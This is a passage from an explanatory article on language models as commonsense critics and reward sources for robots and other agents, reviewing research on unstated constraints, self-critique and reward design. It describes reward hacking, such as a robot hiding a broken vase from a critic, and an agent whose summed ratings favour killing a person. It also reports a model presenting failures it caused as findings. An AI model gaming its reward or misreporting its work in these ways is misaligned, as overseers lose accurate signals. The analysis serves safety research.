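# Language models as commonsense critics and reward sources for other agents

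## Unstated constraints and the idea of asking a language model

A language-model critic is a language model that judges the plans, actions or outputs of another AI system, called the actor. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict and produce text. The actor may be a robot, a game-playing program or another language model, and its designers may then train it on the critic's judgements. When the critic has to process pictures or video, it is a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text.

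Interest in critics of this kind comes from the old problem that people giving instructions leave most of what they want unsaid, because any other person would take it for granted. *Task Success is not Enough* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that is told to hand someone a pair of scissors and might hold them out point first. The robot would have followed the instruction but broken an unstated constraint, meaning something the person wanted respected but did not mention.

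### What a reward leaves out

The gap is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, a standard way of training an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action. The rule that turns its observations into a choice of action is its policy. A reward function assigns a number to what happened, and training adjusts the policy so that choices which led to higher totals become more likely. As Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, the agent should maximize the expected sum of rewards over an episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish:

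V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here π is the policy, s and a are the state of the world and the action at each step, and E is the average over random outcomes. The reward R has to include everything the designer cares about, and somebody has to supply it. In a video game, the score can often serve as R. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that most real tasks have no score, and that for answering emails or running a business, the objective exists only in the user's intentions.

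*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual example. A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. To use invented numbers, suppose the designer gives 100 points for delivering the box and deducts 1 for every step. The straight line takes 8 steps and breaks the vase, while the detour takes 10 and avoids it. The straight line earns 92 and the detour 90, so training favours the straight line. Because R has no term for the vase or anything else in the way, the two saved steps decide the route.

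Amodei and colleagues describe an objective that concerns only one aspect of a large environment as implicitly indifferent to all other aspects, because it gives them zero weight. An agent may then cause major disruption for a tiny advantage at its task. They write that the designer should have formalized something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

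Guan and colleagues describe the same gap in set notation. S_g is the set of all end states that satisfy the instruction, and S_g* is the smaller set that also satisfies common human preferences. States in S_g but outside S_g* count as success even though nobody wanted them. A reward given for reaching any state in S_g is the same for these states as for the good ones.

### Why a longer list does not close the gap

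Deducting 3 points for a broken vase would fix this case, because the straight line would then earn 89, less than the detour. But Amodei and colleagues consider a room with many other things the robot could damage, such as walls or an electrical socket it could short out. Identifying and penalizing every possible disruption may not be feasible.

Murphy retells a much larger version of the story, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom's agent turns the whole world into a paperclip factory. Murphy explains this by saying that the user "forgot to specify various constraints". There is an old argument that even a careful user would fail to specify them all, although "forgot" implies otherwise.

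In *Circumscription* (1980), the computer scientist McCarthy discussed this problem as the qualification problem. He wanted to write everyday knowledge as sentences of logic from which a program could deduce what to do. But the rule that a rowboat will get you across a river holds only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another.

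McCarthy illustrated the point with a well-known puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river in a two-seat boat. A listener proposes walking to a bridge. When told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When the exasperated questioner reveals the solution, the listener objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. The questioner can keep amending the puzzle, but its text never rules out the next suggestion.

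McCarthy's list contains what must hold for an action to work, while the robot designer's contains what must hold for the result to be acceptable. (The 2016 paper mentions a related difficulty in a footnote, the frame problem, which is roughly how to state concisely what an action leaves unchanged.) But both lists are open-ended because the world contains more kinds of circumstance than anyone can write down beforehand. McCarthy's remedy was a formal rule for jumping to conclusions, which assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. To use this rule, someone must still put the relevant common sense into logical form.

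Gaps in a list do more damage when an optimizer is searching for high scores. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a case where a system's best strategy is a behaviour X that its designers dislike, so they add a penalty P that they believe excludes everything of that sort. The next-best strategy may then be X′, the behaviour most similar to X that does not trigger P. In the room with the box, a robot penalized for breaking the vase can still shove it aside with the box, soaking the carpet. The vase is intact, the path is still 8 steps long, and the score is back to 92.

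According to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, the pattern arises only when a system searches for whatever promotes its goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to check every option similar to the forbidden one, and the goal doesn't fully capture what people value. In noughts and crosses, a designer can inspect all nine squares and be certain that none is a near-substitute for the centre. But if designers forbid a happiness-maximizing machine to administer heroin, it will very likely find another chemical or trick that has much the same effect.

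### The proposal

The same entry says the patching would end if an agent already contained all the relevant dimensions of human value. Its designers could then tell it to do X "but not low-value X", and that one instruction would cover every bad strategy. The entry raises this possibility mainly to show how much complexity the phrase "low-value" hides, but language models made it seem possible to try.

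The proposal is to let a language model supply the missing constraints, since it can judge cases that nobody listed. A person or program describes to the model what the actor did or is about to do, and asks whether a reasonable person would object. The designer no longer has to foresee the vase, the socket and the wet carpet, because the model only has to recognize what is wrong with the case described. Leike and colleagues had already built their research programme on a similar assumption, that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They also remarked that existing human prose contains a lot of useful information about human intentions.

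Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reward Design with Language Models* that language models have relevant knowledge because the scale of their training text gives them "commonsense priors about human behavior". *Learning to Query Internet Text for Informing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) is more cautious, saying that an agent can get from a language model only information that appeared repeatedly in its training data. Such information is what people usually mean by common sense, and it differs from the knowledge found in texts about a particular domain. On that account, a critic should know that vases break and that owners mind, but it can't know that a particular vase is already cracked and about to be thrown away unless someone tells it.

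Guan and colleagues also limit the claim. They would use a language model to check the softer requirements that a plan can violate while still succeeding, as in the scissors example, and leave other tools to check whether the plan will work. Researchers can test this practical proposal without settling the larger dispute over whether a model that can answer such questions therefore contains a specification of human values.

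### Four places where the verdict can enter

The simplest way to use a critic's verdict is as **comments on a plan** or on a recording of behaviour. Guan and colleagues give the model a prompt containing up to 30 frames from a video of the robot, in order, and two written examples of the kind of answer wanted. The model returns a list of undesirable behaviours in ordinary sentences, which may be empty. The system consults the model once per recorded attempt, and another program then revises the robot's instructions and tries again. A critic can comment in the same way on a written plan before the agent acts. The effect of the comments depends on what the planner does with them.

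A language model's verdict can also serve as a reward. Kwon and colleagues build a prompt from four pieces of text: a description of the task, the user's objective (as examples or a description), an account of what happened in the episode, and a question asking whether the behaviour met the objective. The model answers in words, and a small program converts the answer to 0 or 1, which the learning algorithm uses like any other reward. In principle this takes one query per episode, but in some of their experiments Kwon and colleagues queried OpenAI's GPT-3 in batches and stored its replies to make fewer calls.

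Other designs query the language model at different times. In *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (Wang, 2024), a language model scores each item the agent encounters in a simulated grid that contains a vase. In Motif, a system Murphy describes, a language model reads text captions of pairs of moments from a computer game and picks the better moment in each pair. A reward model, which is a network that learns from these judgements, then scores new behaviour. The language model makes all its judgements before the actor's training starts.

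**A veto** blocks an action outright. The critic receives the current situation and the actor's proposed action, then permits or refuses the action, sometimes offering a safe substitute. It must answer before the actor acts, so the system has to consult it at every step, or at least at every step that might be dangerous. The scheme predates its language-model version. Wang summarizes earlier work in which a human overseer watched an agent play Atari games, replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one, and replaced the reward with a penalty.

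Leike and colleagues argue for blocking actions rather than penalizing them because larger rewards later on can compensate for a penalty. The 3-point penalty for breaking the vase stops working as soon as breaking it saves four steps, whereas no reward can offset a veto. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the softer approaches between the two. In text adventure games, it combines a language model's judgement of whether an action is immoral with the agent's own estimate of how much reward the action will bring, and uses the result to guide the agent's choice of actions.

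Lastly, a language model can **write reward code in advance**. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates models that provide reward values themselves from models that write a program to calculate them. Eureka, another system in Murphy's account, uses the second approach. Its language model receives the source code of a robot simulator, earlier reward functions, and a score for how well each function worked. It then writes new reward functions in Python. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each, the scores go back into the prompt, and the cycle repeats.

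Here the system consults the language model only between training runs, so the reward takes little compute and is open to inspection. But this also brings back part of the problem that the proposal was supposed to remove. The language model now writes the list of terms instead of a person, but the list is still finite, so it must already include a term for the vase when the robot first encounters it.

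### Two questions about accuracy

It is natural to ask how good such a critic is, but that covers two separate questions.

One test of a critic is how accurately it judges ordinary behaviour. Researchers collect plans or recordings produced without regard to the critic, have people mark the faults, and compare those marks with the critic's reports. Recall is the share of real faults that the critic reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct. The false-pass rate is the share of bad plans or answers that it accepts.

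The other is how accurate the critic stays on behaviour selected for scoring well with it. A verdict used as a reward is a proxy reward, the number that training pushes up in place of the true objective. The true objective is what the designers want, including the unstated constraints. For example, a critic might detect every broken vase left in view but miss every one that the robot has swept behind a curtain. Nobody hides vases in a sample of ordinary recordings, so the critic's measured accuracy could be close to perfect. If the robot is then trained on that critic's score, sweeping the vase behind the curtain carries no penalty and saves two steps. Over thousands of episodes, the robot may well do this by chance, and training may then reinforce it. From that point the critic could be wrong about nearly every episode, although the critic itself has not changed. A blind spot is a kind of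 bad behaviour that a critic accepts regularly, as opposed to by chance. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward by exploiting such blind spots, without serving the true objective.

Before language models were used as critics and reward sources, Leike and colleagues described a problem with reward models that learn from human feedback. Such models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those in their training data, but an actor that is still learning keeps producing new ones. In a complex enough environment, it might even reach inputs that the model wrongly scores highly. Improving the reward model solves this in principle. Leike and colleagues called the question of whether it can do so in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

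How much a critic's mistakes matter depends on how its verdict is used. A planner that revises one plan after one round of comments has little chance to exploit them, but one that drafts five hundred plans and keeps the one the critic rates highest is much more likely to pick a plan the critic has overrated, even without any training. Using the verdict as a reward pushes the agent towards the critic's errors in every episode. A veto can have the same effect if the agent keeps learning, because any behaviour that passes the veto and still earns a high reward will become more common. With reward code, the robot can learn to exploit mistakes in the program, and no language model checks its behaviour during training.

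## Language models as critics of plans and recorded behaviour

In the least intrusive arrangement, the critic only comments on plans, and the planner, usually also a language model, revises them. The critic receives a draft and the task description and returns a verdict, often with reasons. If the verdict is favourable, the draft becomes the final plan. Otherwise, a small program adds the draft and the objections to the planner's prompt and asks for another attempt, typically up to a limit of ten or fifteen attempts.

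This loop does not train either model. The critic's objections are only added to the planner's prompt, so any improvement they bring is lost when the task ends. The critic can still do harm by approving a bad plan, which ends the loop, or by rejecting a good plan, whose replacement may be worse.

### Correctness and style

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model can stand in for a person in judging a plan's style, but should not be trusted to judge whether the plan works. Their "hard" critics check that each action is possible when its turn comes, that there is enough time and resources, and that the plan reaches the goal. Their "soft" critics, the role they allow a language model to fill, check matters of style such as whether the plan makes sense to an onlooker and fits people's preferences.

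In the LLM-Modulo design, a language model drafts plans and a set of critics examines each one. A controller merges their objections into the next prompt. For puzzles written in a formal planning language, the hard critic can be VAL, a program that steps through a plan and tests every action against the rules. VAL is sound, so it never passes an invalid plan as long as its rules are correct.

A draft counts as a solution once all the hard critics accept it. The soft critics' approval is optional, so a plan to hand over scissors point first could be accepted even if a soft critic objects. A designer who cares about unstated constraints would have to require that approval, but the soft critics' false alarms would then block acceptable plans.

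Some common-sense requirements can also be turned into automated checks. Kambhampati and colleagues did this in a travel-planning test, for requirements such as offering a variety of attractions. A language model wrote working code for several of the checks and, with light human supervision, listed which critics the task needed. The loop of planning and checking solved about six times as many problems as the baselines. However, the coded checks still cover only a finite list of requirements.

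There are also theoretical reasons to distrust language models as hard critics. A language model uses a fixed amount of computation for each word or word fragment it produces, however difficult the question. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that it retrieves something resembling an answer instead of working one out. Leike and colleagues built their programme on the assumption that checking is easier than producing. That assumption has a basis in complexity theory, but there it concerns procedures that compute their answers. If a model retrieves its verdicts, their quality should not depend on the problem's difficulty. Kambhampati and colleagues also see no reason to expect relevant criticism from a model trained on correct work but not on corrections.

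### Experiments on self-critique

The same group had already tested whether a model could check its own plans. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write and critique plans for 100 Blocksworld problems. In this puzzle, a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks and can pick up only a block with nothing on top. GPT-4's first drafts solved 40 problems. With up to 15 rounds of self-critique it solved 55, and with the plan validator VAL as the critic it solved 88.

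VAL also checked GPT-4's verdicts on the final plans. GPT-4 accepted 54 of the 55 valid plans and 38 of the 45 invalid ones, a false-positive rate of 84%.

That figure is hard to interpret because GPT-4's own verdicts helped decide which plans were final. The loop usually replaced bad drafts that GPT-4 rejected, while those it accepted stayed in the count. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4's verdicts on 500 Blocksworld plans, and GPT-4 passed only 64 of the 345 invalid ones (18.6%). Differences in the prompts may explain part of the gap, but repetition also matters. If each bad draft independently has an 18.6% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of eight gets through is about 81%. A critic's error rate on single plans therefore understates how often a loop will end with a bad plan.

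Stechly and colleagues added three tasks. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and objects. Self-critique made GPT-4 worse at all three, mostly because it rejected correct answers, including 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. When GPT-4 objected to a colouring, it often cited links that did not exist.

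A reliable signal to stop seems to have helped GPT-4 more than comments on its errors did. In one version of the experiment, Stechly and colleagues removed feedback, asked GPT-4 the same question up to 25 times, and had a sound program pick out any correct answer. In every task except Blocksworld, this did better than feedback naming the first error. In Blocksworld, such feedback raised the score to 87%, against 72% for repeated asking.

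Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind got a very different result in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025). When Gemini 1.5 Pro criticized its own Blocksworld plans without an outside checker, its score rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. With VAL as the critic, it reached 91.5%. The table compares the share of problems solved in the two sets of experiments.

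| Task | Model | One attempt | Self-critique | Sound program as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (Stechly and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 5% | 3% | 38% |
| Graph colouring | GPT-4 | 16% | 2% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | GPT-4 | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | GPT-4 | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| Blocksworld (Bohnet and colleagues) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
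| Logistics (parcel deliveries) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |

Much of the improvement came from the critic's instructions. The prompt contained the rules of the puzzle and instructions to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check them, and write out the resulting state. VAL follows more or less the same procedure, but the model carried it out in prose. For the two Blocksworld results, the model also criticized each plan five times, and the majority verdict was used.

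Bohnet and colleagues then removed these instructions one after another, on 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks, where first drafts scored about 56%. The loop scored 79.5% with the full instructions and no voting, 74.4% without the rules, and 64.0% without the rules or the numbered steps. Then removing the request to check each action lowered the score to 57.5%, hardly better than having no critic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o also gained more than 20 points in Blocksworld from self-critique, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B gained nothing there.

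All these models date from 2024, before models that routinely write out long reasoning became standard. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) tests one of the later models, GPT-5, in combination with a model checker, a program that searches for any way a formal description could break a logical rule. The language model translates a plan into a formal description, and the checker gives the verdict. GPT-5's translations led to the right verdict 95.89% of the time, against about 52% for GPT-4o. The result fits LLM-Modulo quite well, since the checker gives the verdict, but the language model still has to describe the plan correctly. Some of GPT-5's descriptions passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do.

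The claim that language models cannot verify plans was therefore too strong. The argument from fixed computation is also much weaker now, because a model that reasons at length before answering uses more computation on harder questions. Kambhampati and colleagues partly anticipated this. They remark that step-by-step prompting changes the question, and they allow that training could teach a model to verify plans, though without guarantees. The lack of a guarantee still matters, because false passes remained the most common error in Bohnet and colleagues' loop, while false alarms were very rare. On their test problems with up to seven blocks, self-critique without voting reached 79.5%, compared with 92.7% for VAL.

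### Faults in behaviour that succeeds

Soft criticism is closer to the problem of unstated constraints, but it is harder to measure because no program like VAL can supply the right answers. Guan, Kambhampati and colleagues used human labels instead. The critic has to recognize end states that satisfy the instruction but not people's unstated preferences (states in S_g but outside S_g*). It has no definition of S_g*, so it must rely on what it learned in training.

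The team collected 175 videos of 51 household tasks and arranged them into 114 test cases. Each case has an instruction, two videos in which the task succeeds but with the same undesirable behaviour, and one video of the task done satisfactorily. People listed the faults in each case and wrote a step-by-step narration of a video showing the undesirable behaviour. For safety and convenience, most of the "robots" were people holding a grabber tool that looks like a robot's gripper. In one case the robot stirs a pan and flips a piece of vegetable onto the stove. In another it picks up a spatula but bumps a pot of eggs towards the edge of the table.

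The main critic was OpenAI's GPT-4V, tested in January 2024. Recall was the share of the most serious faults listed by people that the critic also reported. People judged each comment to measure precision, so a critic could get credit for a real fault that was missing from the list. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision took the same test, but it could accept only 16 images at a time, while GPT-4V received up to 30.

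| | GPT-4V | GPT-4V with people checking its claims | Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 69.4% | 62.8% | 18.2% |
| Precision, on faulty videos | 62.2% | 98.0% | 44.9% |
| Faulty videos in which it reported a fault | 93.0% | 78.1% | 43.0% |
| Good videos that it passed | 6.1% | 98.2% | 71.9% |

GPT-4V reported a fault in 93% of the faulty videos and 94% of the good ones, so its yes-or-no verdict did not help tell them apart. Its recall of 69% without being told what to look for therefore overstates how useful it was as a critic. The 62% precision is also too favourable, because it covers only videos that contained a fault. With equal numbers of good and faulty videos, and as many comments on each, precision would be about half that.

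Most of GPT-4V's errors were visual. In its 262 comments on videos of faulty behaviour, Guan and colleagues counted 116 "visual grounding errors", where it described something that had not happened. It sometimes got causes wrong, by linking unrelated events or blaming an event that never took place. Only two comments contained errors of judgement. In one, GPT-4V objected that the robot had released the scissors above the table, where they might fall, although the person already had a firm hold of them.

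Two further tests suggest that GPT-4V had more knowledge of good behaviour than its verdicts showed. In one, GPT-4 read the human narrations instead of watching the videos, and it located and explained the fault in 110 of the 114 cases. Guan and colleagues concede that this test was easy, because a person who writes "spills some orange juice onto the table" has already done most of the work of spotting the fault. The narrations also described only faulty videos, so the test could not measure how often GPT-4 would find fault with a harmless one.

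In the other test, GPT-4V compared a good video with a faulty one and preferred the good one 95.6% of the time. But when given a good video and its mirror image, it nearly always said one of them was flawed.

The figures in the middle column come from a test in which people stood in for a perfect vision system, telling GPT-4V which events in its comments had not occurred and letting it revise its answer. GPT-4V usually deleted the comment instead of correcting it, so precision rose to 98% while recall fell to 63%. After revising, it passed 98% of the good videos, but the share of faulty videos it passed rose from 7% to 22%. Guan and colleagues propose that specialized vision models, depth sensors or microphones could do this checking. Since these would make mistakes, 98% precision is best treated as an upper limit for GPT-4V with this method. All these figures are for models from early 2024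 and are weak evidence of what later vision-language models can see.

### From criticism to better behaviour

A critic can be right about a fault without explaining what the actor should change. Only 69% of the comments that correctly identified a fault also gave its cause in a form the robot could use. Guan and colleagues tested the complete feedback loop on a real robot arm in five table-top tasks. A language model wrote the arm's control program from a small set of commands (move, rotate, grip with a given force, pause), and GPT-4V critiqued a video of each attempt.

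After one criticism, the program corrected the scissors task by turning the gripper 180 degrees. The robot needed about three attempts to learn to hold an open bag by its opening, two to put down a knife gently, and around five to stop squashing a piece of bread. It never managed to take a spoon out of a jar of pasta sauce cleanly. GPT-4V's feedback was that sauce had dripped on the counter while the robot moved the spoon, and the program then moved the spoon along a different path. Neither model's output included the solution, which was to wait for the sauce to drip back into the jar, even though the program had a command for pausing.

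The spoon example also shows a weakness in the division between correctness and style. Not wanting drips on the counter is a preference, but avoiding them requires predicting how sauce behaves, and LLM-Modulo assigns that kind of causal reasoning to hard critics. Many unstated household constraints combine preference and prediction in this way. For example, a critic of a written plan can enforce a preference for keeping carrots in their bag only if it predicts that they will fall out when the bag is held by the bottom.

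A critic can also turn its objections into rules that outlast a single task. In a system described by Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, OpenAI's o3-mini reads records of complete attempts by another model, GPT-4.1, and writes rules of the form

G(φ_s ⇒ X φ_a)

which means "whenever situation φ_s holds, the next action must satisfy φ_a". One such rule, from the computer game Minecraft, forbids making a wooden pickaxe when the agent already has one. A separate program then enforces the rules by refusing actions that break them. On 100 simulated household tasks, this raised completion rates by 25% over the same kind of planner without the critic.

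Most of that gain is in competence rather than safety, however. Human experts write LogicGuard's safety rules, and the critic adds rules against waste and impossible actions. The critic can write a rule only about a situation that appears in a recording, so it can't add a rule against breaking vases until one has been broken. The system also drops a rule if the actor tries to break it too many times, which is sensible for a rule about spare pickaxes but would be a poor way to protect a vase.

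Planners still make many errors that a critic could catch. *VerifyLLM* (2025) examined robot plans that very small language models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) wrote for 71 instructions. On average, each plan lacked 10 or 11 necessary actions, including safety checks that a person would think of.

Much larger models have trouble even with explicit constraints. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added a single sentence to standard planning problems, such as a requirement to move the yellow block immediately after the red one. This roughly halved the performance of four reasoning models. Such rules are arbitrary, not common sense, so the result doesn't show that the same models would overlook a commonsense constraint such as avoiding a vase. But it suggests that a planner may fail to follow a critic's objection even when it is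 clearly stated.

### Judging one's own work

Office work depends on unstated expectations as much as housework does. The research group Epoch AI has tested leading models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing charts and planning research, and marked the results against the requirements it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of those requirements in October 2026. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the text limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. People don't usually tell a researcher to leave subjects room to reply, and GPT-6 Astra missed the problem both when designing the experiment and when reading the results.

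A follow-up in November 2026 tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Self-critique may well miss an oversight like GPT-6 Astra's, because the same model writes the draft and judges whether it is good enough. This is less of a problem in Blocksworld, where carefully checking each step against the rules settles whether the plan works. A chart or a research plan has no such check, so a model that does not see the flaws in its own draft is likely to stop revising and accept work that a person would have sent back.

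## Scores and comparisons from a language model as the reward

A planner can ignore a critic's comment, and the comment's effect ends with the task. When the critic's verdicts are used as rewards, each verdict changes the policy slightly, and the changes last. Each verdict also has to become a number, which the learning algorithm adds to the actor's other rewards. A critic whose individual verdicts are all sensible can therefore still provide a bad reward, if the wrong behavior receives the highest total.

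### Scoring an episode against a stated wish

In the most direct method, used by Kwon and colleagues, GPT-3 reads an account of an episode and its yes or no answer becomes a reward of 1 or 0. They tried it on three games. For each user objective, they wrote down the correct reward but did not show it to GPT-3, so they could check how often GPT-3's rewards were right and how often the trained agent did what the user wanted.

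In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a way to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The agent was the responder and had to learn what a particular user considered an acceptable offer, such as at least 30% or 60% of the money. GPT-3's prompt included sample offers, each marked acceptable or not, but not the user's rule. With ten samples, GPT-3 did about as well as a small supervised model trained on the same samples. With one sample and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate, while the supervised model, which couldn't use the explanation, got worse. Without the explanation, GPT-3's accuracy on one sample fell by about 32% on average.

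The matrix games were small two-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a table gives the payoffs for each pair of choices. GPT-3 had to identify, without any samples in the prompt, which outcomes met a well-known standard, such as equal payoffs or the highest total payoff. In DealOrNoDeal, an agent called Alice bargains with a partner over books, hats and balls for up to 100 steps. The user wants a certain bargaining style, such as stubborn, competitive or versatile (never making the same proposal twice). For this task, the prompt contained three sample negotiations with verdicts and explanations.

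| | Ultimatum Game | Matrix games | DealOrNoDeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards, GPT-3 | 91% | 61% | 90% |
| Correct rewards, baseline | 67% | 19% | 50% |
| Agent accuracy, trained on GPT-3's rewards | 90% | 88% | 80% |
| Agent accuracy, trained on the baseline's rewards | 67% | 54% | 33% |
| Agent accuracy, trained on the correct reward | 100% | 100% | 84% |

In the matrix games, the baseline was GPT-3 prompted without the objective. In the other two games, the baseline was the supervised model, which would have needed hundreds more labelled negotiations to match GPT-3 in DealOrNoDeal.

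The share of correct rewards was a rough guide to how well the agent learned. In the matrix games, 61% accuracy was enough for fairly good agents. GPT-3 got no credit for a list with any mistake in it, but an agent needs to find only one acceptable outcome. For the versatile style in DealOrNoDeal, accuracy overstated how useful the supervised model's rewards were. The model labelled about as accurately as GPT-3, but it answered "no" 96% of the time, and an agent that almost never receives a reward has little to learn from.

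Kwon and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which ten people each picked a bargaining style and explained three examples of it. The participants rated the resulting agents an average of 3.7 out of 5 for matching the style, compared with 1.6 for agents trained on the same examples with the verdicts reversed.

In all of these tests, though, the user specified the wanted behaviour by name or by example. GPT-3 usefully worked out the details, but it was asked only whether the episode showed that behaviour, so a stubborn negotiator who also lied to Bob would presumably still have received a reward of 1.

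### Similarity between a picture and a sentence

Many robots and simulators produce images, and somebody has to turn these into text before a language model can read them. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, skipped that step by using CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. CLIP converts an image into a list of numbers (a vector) and a sentence into another vector, and its training brings the two closer together when the sentence describes the image. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

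R(s) = (g · x) / (‖g‖ ‖x‖)

Here g is the vector for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" and x is the vector for the current camera image. The system can calculate how closely the two match for every frame, without asking a model for a verdict.

A simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses this way, including kneeling and the splits, with a success rate of 100% as judged by one of the researchers. It reached 64% for hands on hips, and 0% for crossed arms and for standing on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the humanoid's round feet make standing on one leg nearly impossible, and that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing. They chose the version of each agent with the highest CLIP reward, so the best-scoring agent for crossed arms never succeeded at the pose. Kneeling worked only with the largest of four CLIP models. With that model, the success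 rate for kneeling was 36% in the simulator's original colours and 91% in more realistic ones.

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) extended the idea to a single agent with thousands of goals given in words. But a similarity score leaves even less room for an unstated constraint than Kwon and colleagues' question did. A robot that kneels on a broken vase matches "a humanoid robot kneeling" about as well as one that kneels on a bare floor. Rocamonde and colleagues say that the reward will be wrong if the sentence leaves out too much of what the person intends, and they recommend independent monitoring of any agent trained this way. They left the reward's robustness to optimization for future work.

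### Pricing events that nobody mentioned

Wang tested whether a language model would penalize things not specified in the task. An agent on a 10-by-10 grid has to collect a key and reach an exit, for which the environment gives 100 points, minus a little for each step. Whenever the agent comes across an item, GPT-3.5 receives a description of what happens on contact with it, with instructions to answer as a socially and morally aware person and rate the event from −10 (most undesired) to 10. The learning algorithm adds this rating to the reward.

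In the simplest world, a vase stands on the shortest path, and GPT-3.5 rated breaking it at −3. After training, a learner without the ratings hit the vase in 215 of 300 evaluation episodes, while the learner with the ratings never hit it. Amodei and colleagues introduced the problem with a very similar example, but here no person had to assign a value to the vase.

The result is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, Wang had already attached the words "breaking a vase" to that square, so GPT-3.5 only had to rate a named event. It didn't have to recognize that a vase was in danger, which was the harder part for the vision-language model that Guan and colleagues tested. Second, the agent also used the ratings before moving, and backed away from a neighbouring item with a probability that depended on how bad the rating was (30% for the vase). This acts as a weak veto, and the experiment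 doesn't separate its effect from that of the reward.

The next world has only two routes to the exit. One passes through ten vases and the other through a person, whom the agent kills on contact. GPT-3.5 rated killing a person at −10, the bottom of the scale. Leaving out the cost of the steps, the totals are:

- ten vases: 100 + 10 × (−3) = 70
- one person: 100 + (−10) = 90

An agent that maximizes the total will kill the person. Each rating is reasonable on its own, since breaking a vase is mildly bad and killing someone is as bad as the scale allows. But Wang chose the ends of the scale by hand, and when the ratings are added, that choice makes killing one person count as much as breaking three and a third vases. The 100 points for the exit were also set by hand. If the only route had gone through the person, killing them would still have scored higher than staying put.

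Adding up ratings is correct only if one event rated −10 is as bad as ten events rated −1, and likewise for every other combination the agent can bring about. A prompt that asks for a number between −10 and 10 doesn't specify this, and people don't use such scales that way either. A longer scale would have fixed this case, but the language model would then have to estimate how many vases a life is worth, and a large enough answer would make all the other terms negligible. An agent in training is also quite likely to find the combinations where the ratings are out of proportion, because they offer easy reward.

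To address this, Wang had GPT-3.5 judge totals directly. After every ten episodes, the program drew two past episodes at random, listed the items the agent had touched in each, and prompted GPT-3.5 to pick the better outcome. It then slightly raised the learned value of every action in the chosen episode. GPT-3.5 judged ten broken vases better than one dead person, but it refused to answer until the prompt called the scenario hypothetical. Wang gives a contradictory account of what the agent did before these comparisons began, so it's unclear how firmly the agent had settled on the route through the person. The agent avoided that route in all of the last ten evaluation episodes.

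A third world shows a milder version of the same problem. It contains a shower, a hamburger and a change of clothes, and the task is still just to reach the exit. When the prompt said the agent was in public, the agent avoided the shower and the clothes but went for the hamburger. When the prompt said it was in private, it went for all three. A single phrase of context changed which actions the agent avoided, which a fixed list of penalties couldn't have done. But because the scale also ran up to +10, the agent took detours for anything GPT-3.5 scored positively, which it wouldn't have done if the scores had only been penalties.

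These worlds are small and built by hand, with a few items whose consequences never vary. To check the ratings, Wang surveyed 15 people about the five kinds of event. GPT-3.5's answers matched the people's average or fell within the spread of their answers, except for eating in public, where some people had pictured a restaurant and others a bus or train.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

Asking which of two outcomes is better avoids the rating scale, but a learning algorithm still needs a number for each outcome. The usual solution is to collect many comparisons and train a reward model r to agree with them. For outcomes a and b, the model's scores imply a probability that a is the better one:

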